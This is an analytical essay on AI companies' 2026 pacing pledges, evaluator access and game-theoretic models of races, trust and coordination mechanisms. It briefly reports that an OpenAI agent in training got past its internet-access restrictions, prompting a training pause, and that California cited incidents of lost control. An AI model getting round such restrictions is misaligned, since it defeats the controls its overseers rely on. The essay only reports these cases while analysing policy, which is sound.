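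Under those limits, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

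Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the stronger promise from September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Anthropic's offer led its closest rival to open up, though less than promised. It is less clear whether either arrangement would let the rivals observe each other's pace. OpenAI's assessors look for misbehaviour in models and gaps in safeguards, and don't check whether the company has slowed down. METR's broader access at Anthropic might let it report a broken promise about pace. But greater openness can also weaken trust. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed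 up its development significantly, and a rival that reads such a report has less reason to expect restraint.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes legislation and describes other voluntary steps. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

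Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals, which makes the delay stronger evidence than a conditional pledge. The delay may also have put it at a competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four new models since mid-October, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a critical and not especially reliable account.

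The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can verify the delay. Anthropic was also still releasing products, including new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. However, the blog found the delay mentioned in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, and concludes that something probably was postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence than the essay, although it doesn't show how much the delay cost.

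Amodei's account of what he calls the race to the top suggests that a company that shows restraint may recover part of what it gives up. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. If careful companies attract better staff, S rises and T falls. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates may cite a practice only because they think it will help them get hired.

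Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each new generation of models hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. Even these totals overstate the slowdown, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. The voluntary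 measure is therefore too small to provide the time Amodei asked for, though *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he said it could grow.

Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want one if every relevant party took part. His answer would show whether he continues because of his rivals, as in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, or because he prefers to. If a developer would refuse even a universal pause, no assurance about its rivals would make it stop.

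### Stopping for one's own safety

Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted its delay, whereas OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then promised a broader pause for its most capable models. OpenAI did not make either pause conditional on what its rivals did.

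These pauses suggest that a developer can find restraint worthwhile, even if others continue, when racing endangers the developer itself. In the running game, a developer that expects to lose 4 from its own accidents if it races is in the same position as an insurer facing the unconditional fine of 4, so restraint is dominant. Once the developer has improved its safeguards, it might expect to lose only 1. T is then 7 and P is 2, so racing is dominant again. A pause of this kind can therefore end while the shared danger remains.

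Lawsuits, customers and regulators can all make an accident expensive for the company that causes it, so the expected loss need not come from a fear of catastrophe. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. A two-week pause also gives rivals much less time to pull ahead than a long slowdown would, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would restrain itself for a year.

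### Who would benefit from a slower race?

Critics also suggest that companies already ahead may have made the offers because they want rules that keep others out. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that large developers can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to shut AI systems down, according to Freedom Bunker. The *Global Times* made a similar objection on behalf of China. Critics also suspect that Amodei's essays were marketing for Anthropic's share offering, which was approaching when he wrote the first of them.

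Even if developers sincerely prefer joint restraint to a race (R > P), their payoffs alone don't determine whether the public would benefit. The public may benefit too if developers prefer restraint because a slower race is safer, but it may lose if they prefer it because the leading companies would spend less on competing with each other and face fewer challengers.

The details of Amodei's proposals offer mixed evidence for the critics' suspicion. The proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small start-ups, and they would keep existing liability in place and let states pass stricter laws. A waiting period for models that greatly advance the frontier would restrict the leader most and give followers time to catch up. Compulsory audits and evaluators fit the suspicion better, because a new challenger would face these costs just as it became a serious competitor.

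### What about human review?

None of these offers commits businesses to human review of the decisions they delegate to AI. The waiting period comes closest, because it gives Anthropic's researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. This matters because Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. But the rule limits when Anthropic may use a model for this research and does not require a person to check each piece of work afterwards. The embedded evaluators examine how developers manage risk, not how a business such as an insurer decides claims.

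South Korea's AI Basic Act, introduced separately from the pacing offers, does address delegation. Transformer reported in January that the act requires human oversight in "high-impact" areas. If such a law covered insurance claims, both insurers would have to keep reviewers, whatever each expected the other to do.

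## Why does trust break down, and why is a race hard to leave?

A developer that offered to slow down in 2026 could not be sure that its rivals would stop too, or would notice in time if it stopped first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study both doubts in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms develop a dangerous technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and each keeps earning from what it has built.

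In one example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of α = 0.5 while it develops and shrink at a rate of β = 0.25 while its rival does. The disaster rate is λ = 1, so if neither firm stops, disaster ends the race after one unit of time on average. The firms discount future profits at r = 0.1. For each unit of current profit, a firm's total discounted profits are 1/r, or 10, if both firms stop immediately, and 1/(r + λ − α + β), or about 1.18, if neither ever stops.

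If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at once. Suppose Firm A stops first. Firm B can now end the danger by stopping too. If it kept racing, its profits would grow at a rate of 0.5 while the risk would destroy them at a rate of 1, so it stops. Firm A can foresee this, so it can safely stop first. Firm B can't credibly threaten to keep racing, because Fudenberg and Koh consider only plans that a firm would carry out.

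### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm may find it hard to prove that it has stopped, as Anthropic's training delay illustrated. Fudenberg and Koh represent this problem as a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to any disaster its rival causes. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

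(λ − α + β)/(rα) = 0.75/0.05 = 15

Stopping together remains an equilibrium, but two rational firms that would both rather stop may race until the disaster arrives, because neither expects the other to hear of its stop soon enough. The critical delay is 15 times the average length of a race only because survival is worth so much in this example.

With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, because it gains a lead until it learns that the other has stopped. When detection is fast, this waiting leads them to develop the technology only slightly too far, and the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

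These results depend on firms being unable to restart once they stop. If a firm could restart, it might threaten to do so to persuade its rival to stop earlier, but Fudenberg and Koh point out that such threats could also prolong the race.

### A rival that may never stop

Now suppose either firm might be one that never stops, whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", although a state that valued victory above survival would behave the same way. In this model, trust is the probability that the rival is rational. This differs from the insurers' belief in each other's restraint, because a firm can be certain its rival is rational and still expect it to race.

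The table gives the value of each course of action when the average delay is 2.

| Course of action | Value per unit of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm races until it finds out | 5.45 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival races until it finds out | 3.24 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never stops | 0.74 |

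Suppose rational firms are expected to stop on a particular date. A firm can stop then, or keep racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If the rival is rational, stopping on the date gains 10 − 5.45 = 4.55 compared with waiting. If the rival never stops, stopping loses 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if trust is at least 0.44/(0.44 + 4.55), or about 9 per cent.

Stopping first without an expected date requires more trust. If the rival is rational, the firm gains only about 2.1 compared with racing forever, because the rival keeps racing for a while before it stops too. Trust must be at least about 17 per cent.

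These two thresholds create three zones:

- With trust below 9 per cent, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, and the disaster is certain to arrive.
- With trust between 9 and 17 per cent, immediate stopping by rational firms and endless racing are both equilibria.
- With trust above 17 per cent, rational firms can still stop immediately, and the chance that two of them race forever is limited.

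That limit depends on the odds of rationality, which are trust divided by one minus trust. These odds are about 0.21 at the upper threshold, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (0.21/odds)². This limit is about 4 per cent when trust is 50 per cent, and 0.3 per cent when trust is 80 per cent. Endless racing becomes unlikely because a rational rival that is still racing will also stop once it notices that the other firm has stopped. The more likely the rival is to be such a firm, the more a firm gains by stopping first.

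Faster detection makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation, so the firm is more tempted to race past the agreed date. The next table shows both effects with the same illustrative values.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What can happen when trust is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
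| 4 | 7% | 30% | Rational firms stop together, or both race forever |
| 2 | 9% | 17% | Both race forever |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | Both race forever |
| 0.25 | 29% | 6% | One firm can stop first and a rational rival follows |

At 8 per cent trust, shortening the delay from 4 to 2 eliminates the equilibrium in which rational firms stop together. Shortening it to 0.25 makes stopping possible again, but with one firm leading and the other following. Even then, the upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever is weak, at about 60 per cent.

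This is a poor argument against letting outside evaluators into AI companies. In the example, faster detection does this damage only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. When trust is higher, faster detection moves the firms directly from the middle zone to the high one.

Katzke and Futerman think two states could trust an arms control agreement if both showed they were reliably rational. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, that would be enough if the average delay were shorter than 15. With a longer delay, two states could each be certain that the other was rational and still race forever.

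### How a stable agreement erodes

An agreement can weaken while everybody is keeping it. Suppose better AI lets an insurer that races alone settle claims even faster, so that T rises from 5 to 5.5 in the insurers' stag hunt. Joint restraint is still an equilibrium because R, at 6, is still higher than T. But the belief threshold rises from 75 per cent to 3/(0.5 + 3), or about 86 per cent. An insurer that is 80 per cent sure that its competitor will show restraint would have kept its reviewers before but now drops them, although it has learned nothing new about its competitor.

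Making the technology more profitable to develop has a similar effect in Fudenberg and Koh's example. When α rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the longest average delay that rules out endless racing between rational firms falls from 15 to about 11. At an average delay of 2, the trust needed to stop together rises from 9 to 13 per cent, and that needed to stop first rises from 17 to 24 per cent. Two firms with 20 per cent trust therefore drop from the high zone to the middle one, where endless racing is an equilibrium.

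A fixed penalty can't prevent this erosion. If an insurer's payoff from racing alone, before the penalty, rises from 8 to 8.5, the penalty has to rise from 3 to 3.5 to keep the belief threshold at 75 per cent.

But trust may grow in the meantime. Katzke and Futerman suggest that verification could mainly serve to establish some initial trust, which would then reinforce itself as states saw each other comply with the treaty. Suppose Firm A is initially 80 per cent sure that Firm B's review is genuine, and that a sham review has a one-in-three chance of being exposed each year. Each year without a scandal makes Firm A more confident, but T also rises by 0.2.

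| Years without a scandal | T | Belief threshold | Firm A's confidence in Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 75% | 80% |
| 1 | 5.2 | 79% | 86% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 83% | 90% |
| 3 | 5.6 | 88% | 93% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | 6.0 | 100% | 97% |

Confidence stays above the threshold for four years, even though each year's checks would usually miss a sham. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that imperfect verification can be enough. But in the fifth year, Firm A trusts Firm B more than ever and still drops its reviewers, because racing alone has become as profitable as joint restraint.

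Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because joint restraint is so much better than a joint race. But that difference does not affect the belief threshold, so their argument works only if the dangers of a joint race also make racing alone less attractive, as they believe.

Better AI could also strengthen an agreement by making human review cheaper. If T rises to 5.5 but cheaper review adds 0.5 to both R and S, the threshold falls from 75 to 71 per cent. Whether better AI erodes restraint therefore depends on whether it helps racers more than it helps reviewers.

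### Why accidents favour the race

Even if the payoffs stay the same, occasional mistakes can move an industry from one equilibrium to the other. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) study populations whose members usually choose the best reply to what others have been doing, but sometimes make a mistake or try something new. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time over the long run in one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable. In a two-party stag hunt with two choices, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, which for the insurers is joint racing.

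Counting mistakes explains why. Suppose ten insurers each compete with one of the other nine, chosen at random, under the conditional penalty of 3. They reconsider their policies one at a time. An insurer restrains if at least three quarters of the other nine do, which means at least seven, since three quarters of nine is 6.75.

| Insurers that restrain | What a restraining insurer sees | What a racing insurer sees | Result |
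|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 of 9 restrain, so it keeps its reviewers | 8 of 9 restrain, so it hires reviewers | All restrain |
| 7 | 6 of 9 restrain, so it drops its reviewers | 7 of 9 restrain, so it hires reviewers | Depends on who reconsiders first |
| 6 | 5 of 9 restrain, so it drops its reviewers | 6 of 9 restrain, so it keeps racing | All race |

The tipping point is seven insurers restraining. If all ten start by restraining, the group reaches that point when three race by mistake, but if all ten start by racing, seven must restrain by mistake. In either case, one more mistake makes the group certain to switch from its starting behavior to the other.

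Suppose each insurer has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake in any year, and corrects it before the next year if the industry has not tipped. Three or more would race by mistake in the same year about once in 87 years, while seven or more would restrain by mistake in the same year about once in 12 million years. If T rose to 5.5, two mistaken racers would be enough to tip the industry into racing, which would happen about once in 12 years, and tipping it back would take eight mistaken restrainers. Erosion therefore makes the agreement more vulnerable to mistakes long before restraint stops being an equilibrium.

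An industry's technology and competitors would change completely in far less than 12 million years, so the very long run is a poor guide to any particular race. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) examines how quickly such populations change. In a large population where anyone may meet anyone else, history largely determines what people do. With 1,000 insurers instead of ten, 250 would have to race by mistake in the same year to end joint restraint, so the industry would probably stay where it started.

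Ellison finds that mistakes can matter much sooner when people deal only with a few neighbours. Suppose the ten insurers serve regions arranged in a ring, and each competes only with the insurers on either side. An insurer now restrains only if both neighbours do, because one out of two is below the threshold of three quarters. If one insurer races by mistake and a neighbour reconsiders before the first corrects its mistake, each gives the other a reason to keep racing, and racing spreads around the ring. If each insurer has a 5 per cent chance of a mistake, at least one of the ten will err in 40 per cent of years. Moving the ring from racing to restraint takes at least five insurers restraining by mistake, one in every second region. Even in a ring of 1,000 insurers, two neighbouring racers would be enough to start the spread of racing.

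But people may also be able to choose their neighbours. *Local Conventions* describes a model in which players pick their location as well as their strategy, and only efficient strategies survive. Careful insurers could gather in a market whose clients penalise a lone racer. An insurer that entered this market would get 6 by restraining and 5 by racing, so it would restrain too. This option is less useful to AI developers that compete for the same customers worldwide.

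The prediction that racing lasts longer also assumes that mistakes are equally common in both equilibria. Kolstad, in *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations*, recounts a proof by Bergin and Lipman (1996) that a population can leave the risk-dominant equilibrium more easily if mistakes are more common there. Insurers that earn only 3 in a race might well experiment more than insurers that each earn 6 under joint restraint. If insurers under joint restraint made mistakes 1 per cent of the time, racing insurers would have to experiment about 15 per cent of the time for a move from racing to restraint to be as likely as the reverse.

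The losses from mistakes have the opposite effect. Kolstad also describes a model by van Damme and Weibull (1998) in which players make fewer mistakes in the risk-dominant equilibrium, and attributes this to players paying attention to how much they lose from a mistake. A careful insurer loses 1 if it races by mistake, while a racing insurer loses 3 if it restrains by mistake. An insurer that guards against larger losses would therefore be less likely to restrain by mistake than to race by mistake.

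Insurers can leave a race by agreement instead of waiting for accidents. If eight insurers agreed to hire reviewers and did so together, the other two would follow. The count of mistakes is more useful as a measure of how many parties have to move together, and many more have to do so to leave a race than to start one.

### What it costs to come back

A race can also change the firms in ways that make restraint less valuable. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models firms that can pause and resume. If two firms are level with each other and a distance D ahead of safety research, which advances at speed g, they have to pause for D/g and bear the risk of disaster the whole time.

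In the earlier example, joint pacing was worth 0.4 to these firms and joint racing 0.345. If the firms are already 0.05 ahead of safety, pausing until safety catches up and then pacing is worth 0.354, still slightly better than racing. At a distance of 0.1, pausing and then pacing is worth only 0.322, so the firms do better to keep racing even if they trust each other completely. The break-even distance is about 0.06. This calculation assumes that the disaster rate is the same at any distance. If the rate rose as the firms got further ahead, continuing to race would also be worth less.

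Fudenberg and Koh describe a related "nothing left to lose" effect, in which a firm that already faces a high permanent risk has less to protect. Suppose stopping prevents the risk from rising further but doesn't remove the existing risk. A firm then stops only if continuing would raise its profits at a rate no higher than

(rate at which the risk rises)/(discount rate + existing risk)

If the risk rises by 0.02 for each unit of progress and the discount rate is 0.05, an existing risk of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.2, so a firm whose profits would grow by 0.15 stops. If the existing risk is 0.15, the limit falls to 0.1, so the same firm continues.

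Neither model includes the loss of human skill that might make delegation hard to reverse. An insurer that has relied on AI for years may have no claims reviewers left, and the people it hires may never have learned to judge a claim without the system. Hila's account of delegation lock-in assumes a similar loss of skill but doesn't measure it. The size of the effect for firms is therefore conjecture, and so is the calculation that follows.

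Suppose an insurer that has dismantled its review department has to pay a one-off cost of 5 to rebuild it. If the insurer weights each year at 0.9 of the year before, that cost is equivalent to 0.5 a year. This lowers R and S by 0.5 for an insurer that returns to restraint, but leaves T and P unchanged. The belief threshold for rehiring reviewers is then (3 + 0.5)/4, or 87.5 per cent, while the threshold is still 75 per cent for an insurer that never dismissed its reviewers. Two insurers that are 80 per cent sure of each other would therefore keep the reviewers they had but would not rehire reviewers they had dismissed.

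Higher costs can change the game itself. The table gives the yearly payoffs for two insurers that have both dismantled their review departments.

| One-off cost of rebuilding | Both rebuild (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Rebuild alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 3 | −0.5 | Stag hunt |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
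| 40 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −4 | Racing is dominant, and both prefer it |

At a cost of 20, both insurers would still be better off if both rebuilt. But neither would rebuild even if it knew the other would, so the race has turned the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 40, they would no longer be better off even if both rebuilt.

The real cost might be much lower, because insurers could recruit experienced reviewers from elsewhere or preserve the skill by having a small team judge a sample of claims independently of the AI system. Data on how long firms take to rebuild such departments and how accurate their new reviewers are would show which row of the table is closest to reality.

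## Which mechanisms remove the race as an equilibrium?

Two insurers that have kept their review departments are still in the stag hunt where R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 0, so each will race if it is sure the other will. A mechanism can remove this equilibrium by making restraint the better choice even for an insurer that expects its competitor to race, by letting one insurer choose first, or by having both decide whether to sign an agreement before they decide about reviewers.

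### Protecting an insurer that restrains alone

Suppose a public fund promises to pay 3.5 to any insurer that restrains while its competitor races.

| | Firm B restrains | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restrains** | 6, 6 | 3.5, 5 |
| **Firm A races** | 5, 3.5 | 3, 3 |

Restraint is now dominant for both insurers, so both restrain and the fund never pays. Any guarantee above 3 has this effect. A guarantee above 7 would create a new problem, because the insurers could earn more than 12 between them if one raced, the other claimed the money and they shared it.

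Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) prove a general version of this result in *K-Implementation*. They consider an outsider who can't change the rules of a game or punish anyone, but can promise payments that depend on what the players do. The outsider can make an outcome everybody's dominant choice by paying only the sum of what each player could gain by departing from it alone. In the original prisoner's dilemma, each insurer gains 2 by leaving joint restraint, so the outsider would have to pay 4 every year. In the stag hunt, neither gains anything by leaving, so the outsider would pay nothing. The clients' conditional penalty doesn't end the race by itself, but it lets an outsider end it with a believable promise that requires no payment.

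Joint racing is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so someone who wanted a race could cause one just as cheaply. A company that sells claims software could promise 1.5 to any insurer that drops its reviewers while its competitor keeps them. T would rise to 6.5, making racing dominant. Both insurers would then race, so the company would pay nothing.

Governments already use a guarantee of this kind to prevent bank runs. Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) describes a bank that can't turn all its assets into cash at once without a loss. Depositors who don't need their money yet do best to leave it in the bank if the others do. If they expect the others to withdraw, they should withdraw too, before the money runs out. With deposit insurance, waiting is better whatever they expect the others to do, so no run happens and, in the simplest version of the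 model, the insurance costs nothing. Diamond and Dybvig think a government's promise is more credible than a private company's, because a government can raise taxes to keep it, while a company has to hold reserves.

Those reserves could be large. If one racer among ten insurers is enough to end restraint, a single racer would mean the fund owed the other nine 31.5 in total. If each insurer raced by mistake in 5 per cent of years, the fund would pay out about 12 a year on average.

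The insurers may also doubt that the fund would pay. An insurer that thinks payment is only 50 per cent likely expects 1.75 from restraining alone, less than the 3 it gets from racing, so joint racing is an equilibrium again. But its belief threshold for restraint falls from 75 to 56 per cent, so even a doubtful guarantee helps. Restraint is dominant only if the insurer is at least 86 per cent sure that the fund would pay.

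A guarantee can also encourage bad behaviour, a problem economists call moral hazard. Diamond and Dybvig note that deposit insurance can affect how much risk a bank's managers take, and expect that the insurance would have to come with regulation. *Bank Runs*, a later extension of their model, finds that insurance can support the best outcome if it is combined with a capital requirement, which makes a bank's owners risk some of their own money.

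The insurers' main temptation would be sham review. Suppose an insurer employs a clerk who signs everything, and claims the 3.5 when its competitor openly races. If the fund believes the claim, the insurer gets 6.5, compared with 3.5 for genuine review. If the fund only refuses the sham claims it detects, it has to detect more than 86 per cent of them to make genuine review worthwhile. If it also fines the insurer 3.5 for each one detected, about 43 per cent is enough. The fund therefore has to check the quality of the claimant's review as well as whether the competitor skipped review.

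*Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) proposes selling such protection. Suppose the 3.5 guarantee costs 0.1 and commits the buyer to restraint. An insured restrainer gets 5.9 if its competitor restrains and 3.4 if its competitor races, which beats racing in both cases. Once each insurer understands that its competitor won't race, it does better to restrain without the policy and save the 0.1. In theory, then, nobody buys the policy, but in practice an insurer that is less than about 97 per cent sure its competitor will restrain would still want it.

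The racer could fund the guarantee instead of taxpayers. Suppose the law lets a careful insurer recover 3.5 from a competitor that has dropped its reviewers, but lets neither recover anything if both have dropped theirs. Restraint then becomes dominant even in the original prisoner's dilemma, because the lone racer's payoff (T) falls from 8 to 4.5 and the careful insurer's payoff (S) rises from 0 to 3.5. A court would still have to judge whose review was effective.

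Of the proposals for slowing AI development, Amodei's call to stop selling advanced chips to adversaries comes closest to a guarantee, but it would slow the rival rather than compensate a developer that restrains itself.

### Protecting only one insurer

The fund needs to protect only one insurer. If only Firm A has the guarantee, restraint is dominant for Firm A. Firm B can infer that Firm A will restrain, so it restrains too, because it gets 6 by matching Firm A and 5 by racing. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, explains that if two players might hold any belief about each other, it is both necessary and sufficient for a policy to make the desired action dominant for one of them.

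Firm B has to be at least 75 per cent sure that Firm A has understood and believed the guarantee, so the offer should be public. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that "divide and conquer" offers like this can work when everyone can see them, but fail when they are private and a party that receives a surprising offer doesn't change its beliefs about what the others were offered.

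If the two firms differ, it matters which one the fund protects. With conditional penalties of 10 for Firm A and 3 for Firm B, Firm A needs 27 per cent confidence in its competitor, while Firm B needs 75 per cent. The fund should therefore protect Firm B, which is more reluctant. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), whose model Heijmans summarises, similarly recommend full subsidies for the parties that matter most to the outcome, or that have the least incentive to act on their own. But if Firm B's clients don't care about review, its payoff from racing alone is still 8. If the fund protected Firm A, Firm B would race anyway and the fund would pay 3.5 every year.

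With more parties, the payer can rank them and pay each just enough to act if everyone ranked above it acts and nobody ranked below it does. Halac's (2024) *Contracting for Coordination* sets out this solution for a payer that can't choose which equilibrium the other parties reach. Segal's (2003) *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* studies the same problem and examines what happens if the payer must also offer everybody the same terms.

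For example, suppose each of ten insurers competes with one of the other nine, chosen at random. If k of the others restrain, an insurer gains 4k/9 − 3 by restraining rather than racing. When this is negative, the payer has to make up the difference. Each subsidy has to be slightly larger than the amount below.

| Place on the list | Others it can count on | Subsidy for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 |
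| 2 | 1 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 8 to 10 | 7 to 9 | 0 |

The total is about 11.7 a year. Equal subsidies would cost 30, because joint racing remains an equilibrium if every insurer gets less than 3. But the list saves little if one racer is enough to end restraint, because nine of the ten insurers would then need the full 3. Only the last could count on all the others to hold back.

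Unlike the guarantee, these subsidies cost money even when they work, because each insurer is paid for its own restraint whatever the others do. But the payer has to check only the insurers it pays, and it may need to pay them less over time. In the simulations in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, the necessary rewards shrank even in games where the planning agent had to keep intervening.

Ranked subsidies treat similar parties very differently. In *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), three workers whose costs of effort differ by about a thousandth of a per cent get rewards of roughly 8, 4 and 2. An insurer ranked last under such a scheme would probably sue. When the parties differ in size, there can be a reason for the order. In one of Halac's examples, a firm raises 1 unit of capital from a small investor and 2 from a large one, and its project is more likely to succeed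 the more it raises. Offering the higher return to the large investor costs the firm 0.4 in total, compared with 0.5 if it favours the small one.

Heijmans argues that equal, partial subsidies can be enough to remove the race as an equilibrium if the parties have small private doubts about the payoffs, as in a global game. In the running game, a subsidy of just over 1 to each insurer makes restraint the better choice for an insurer that is 50 per cent confident the other will also show restraint. This costs about 2 a year, while a subsidy that makes restraint dominant for one insurer costs 3. However, if the insurers know the payoffs exactly, joint racing remains an equilibrium under the partial subsidies.

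Heijmans also warns against pushing too hard for one outcome when nobody knows which is best, citing nuclear power. Light water reactors came to dominate the industry after an American naval officer favoured them, although evidence now suggests two rival designs were better. A permanent guarantee for human review could similarly keep people reviewing routine claims long after AI systems became more reliable than they are.

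### Moving first

The firms can avoid the race without anyone paying for it if Firm A decides first, in a way that Firm B can see and Firm A can't undo. If Firm A restrains, Firm B gets 6 by restraining and 5 by racing, so it restrains. If Firm A races, so does Firm B. Firm A therefore gets 6 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it restrains. Firm B could threaten to race whatever Firm A does, but carrying out the threat after Firm A restrains would lower Firm B's payoff from 6 to 5, so Firm A has no reason to believe it.

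Firm A also needs less trust than when the insurers choose at the same time. If Firm B notices the commitment and follows it with probability v, and otherwise races, Firm A expects 6v from restraint and 3 from racing. Restraint is then at least as good as racing if v is 50 per cent or more, compared with 75 per cent in the simultaneous game. The threshold is lower because a first mover that races will certainly meet another racer, while a racer in the simultaneous game may meet a careful competitor and get 5. If ten insurers choose in turn and one racer is enough to end restraint, the first needs each of the others to be about 93 per cent likely to follow.

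In the original prisoner's dilemma, moving first would be a mistake, because Firm B would respond by racing and get 8. Even in the stag hunt, an announcement about hiring may not be enough if Firm A can reverse it before Firm B responds. Firm A could instead give customers a right to human review in its policies. Competitors could read the clause, customers could sue if Firm A ignored it, and it would bind Firm A until the policies expired.

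In *Racing to Ruin*, two rational firms stop together if each sees at once when the other stops for good. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, because each knows that the remaining firms will see it stop, and so on down to the last one, which prefers to stop too. But the firms may develop a dangerous technology before they stop. In the general model, they can continue until the disaster rate reaches the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and they always go at least as far as a monopolist would.

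In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can restart, a firm can still pause alone and benefit from its rival's wish to avoid a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh use this to put an upper bound on the probability of disaster in any equilibrium where firms carry out only credible plans.

Anthropic's unconditional promise to admit outside evaluators was a first move, and OpenAI partly followed. Its training delay was less suitable as a first move, because outsiders couldn't verify it and it was due to end whatever its rivals did.

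### Agreements that bind only if everyone signs

The insurers could also sign a contract that takes effect only if both sign and requires them to keep their reviewers. If they expect to race should the contract fail, Firm A's payoffs are as follows.

| | Firm B signs | Firm B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A signs** | 6 | 3 |
| **Firm A refuses** | 3 | 3 |
| **Firm A signs, with a payment of 0.2 if the contract fails** | 6 | 3.2 |

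Without the payment, signing is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. But neither insurer gains by signing alone, so both refusing is still an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, because any chance that the other insurer will sign makes signing the better choice. The contract also works in the original prisoner's dilemma, because an insurer that refuses gets 3 from joint racing instead of the 8 it would get by racing alone.

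Even small costs make the contract less certain to succeed. If signing costs 0.1 in legal fees, an insurer will sign only if it thinks the other is at least 3 per cent likely to sign. In a group of ten, where one refusal voids the contract, it will sign only if it thinks each of the others is at least about 69 per cent likely to do so.

Avramopoulos analyses a similar mechanism for internet companies that would all benefit from a more secure network, but only if enough of them adopt it. They vote on adoption, and if every company votes in favour, any that fails to adopt must pay at least what adoption would have cost. The threshold could be lower than unanimity, because one software error among thousands of companies could otherwise block the plan. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter similarly collects pledges only if a project reaches its target.

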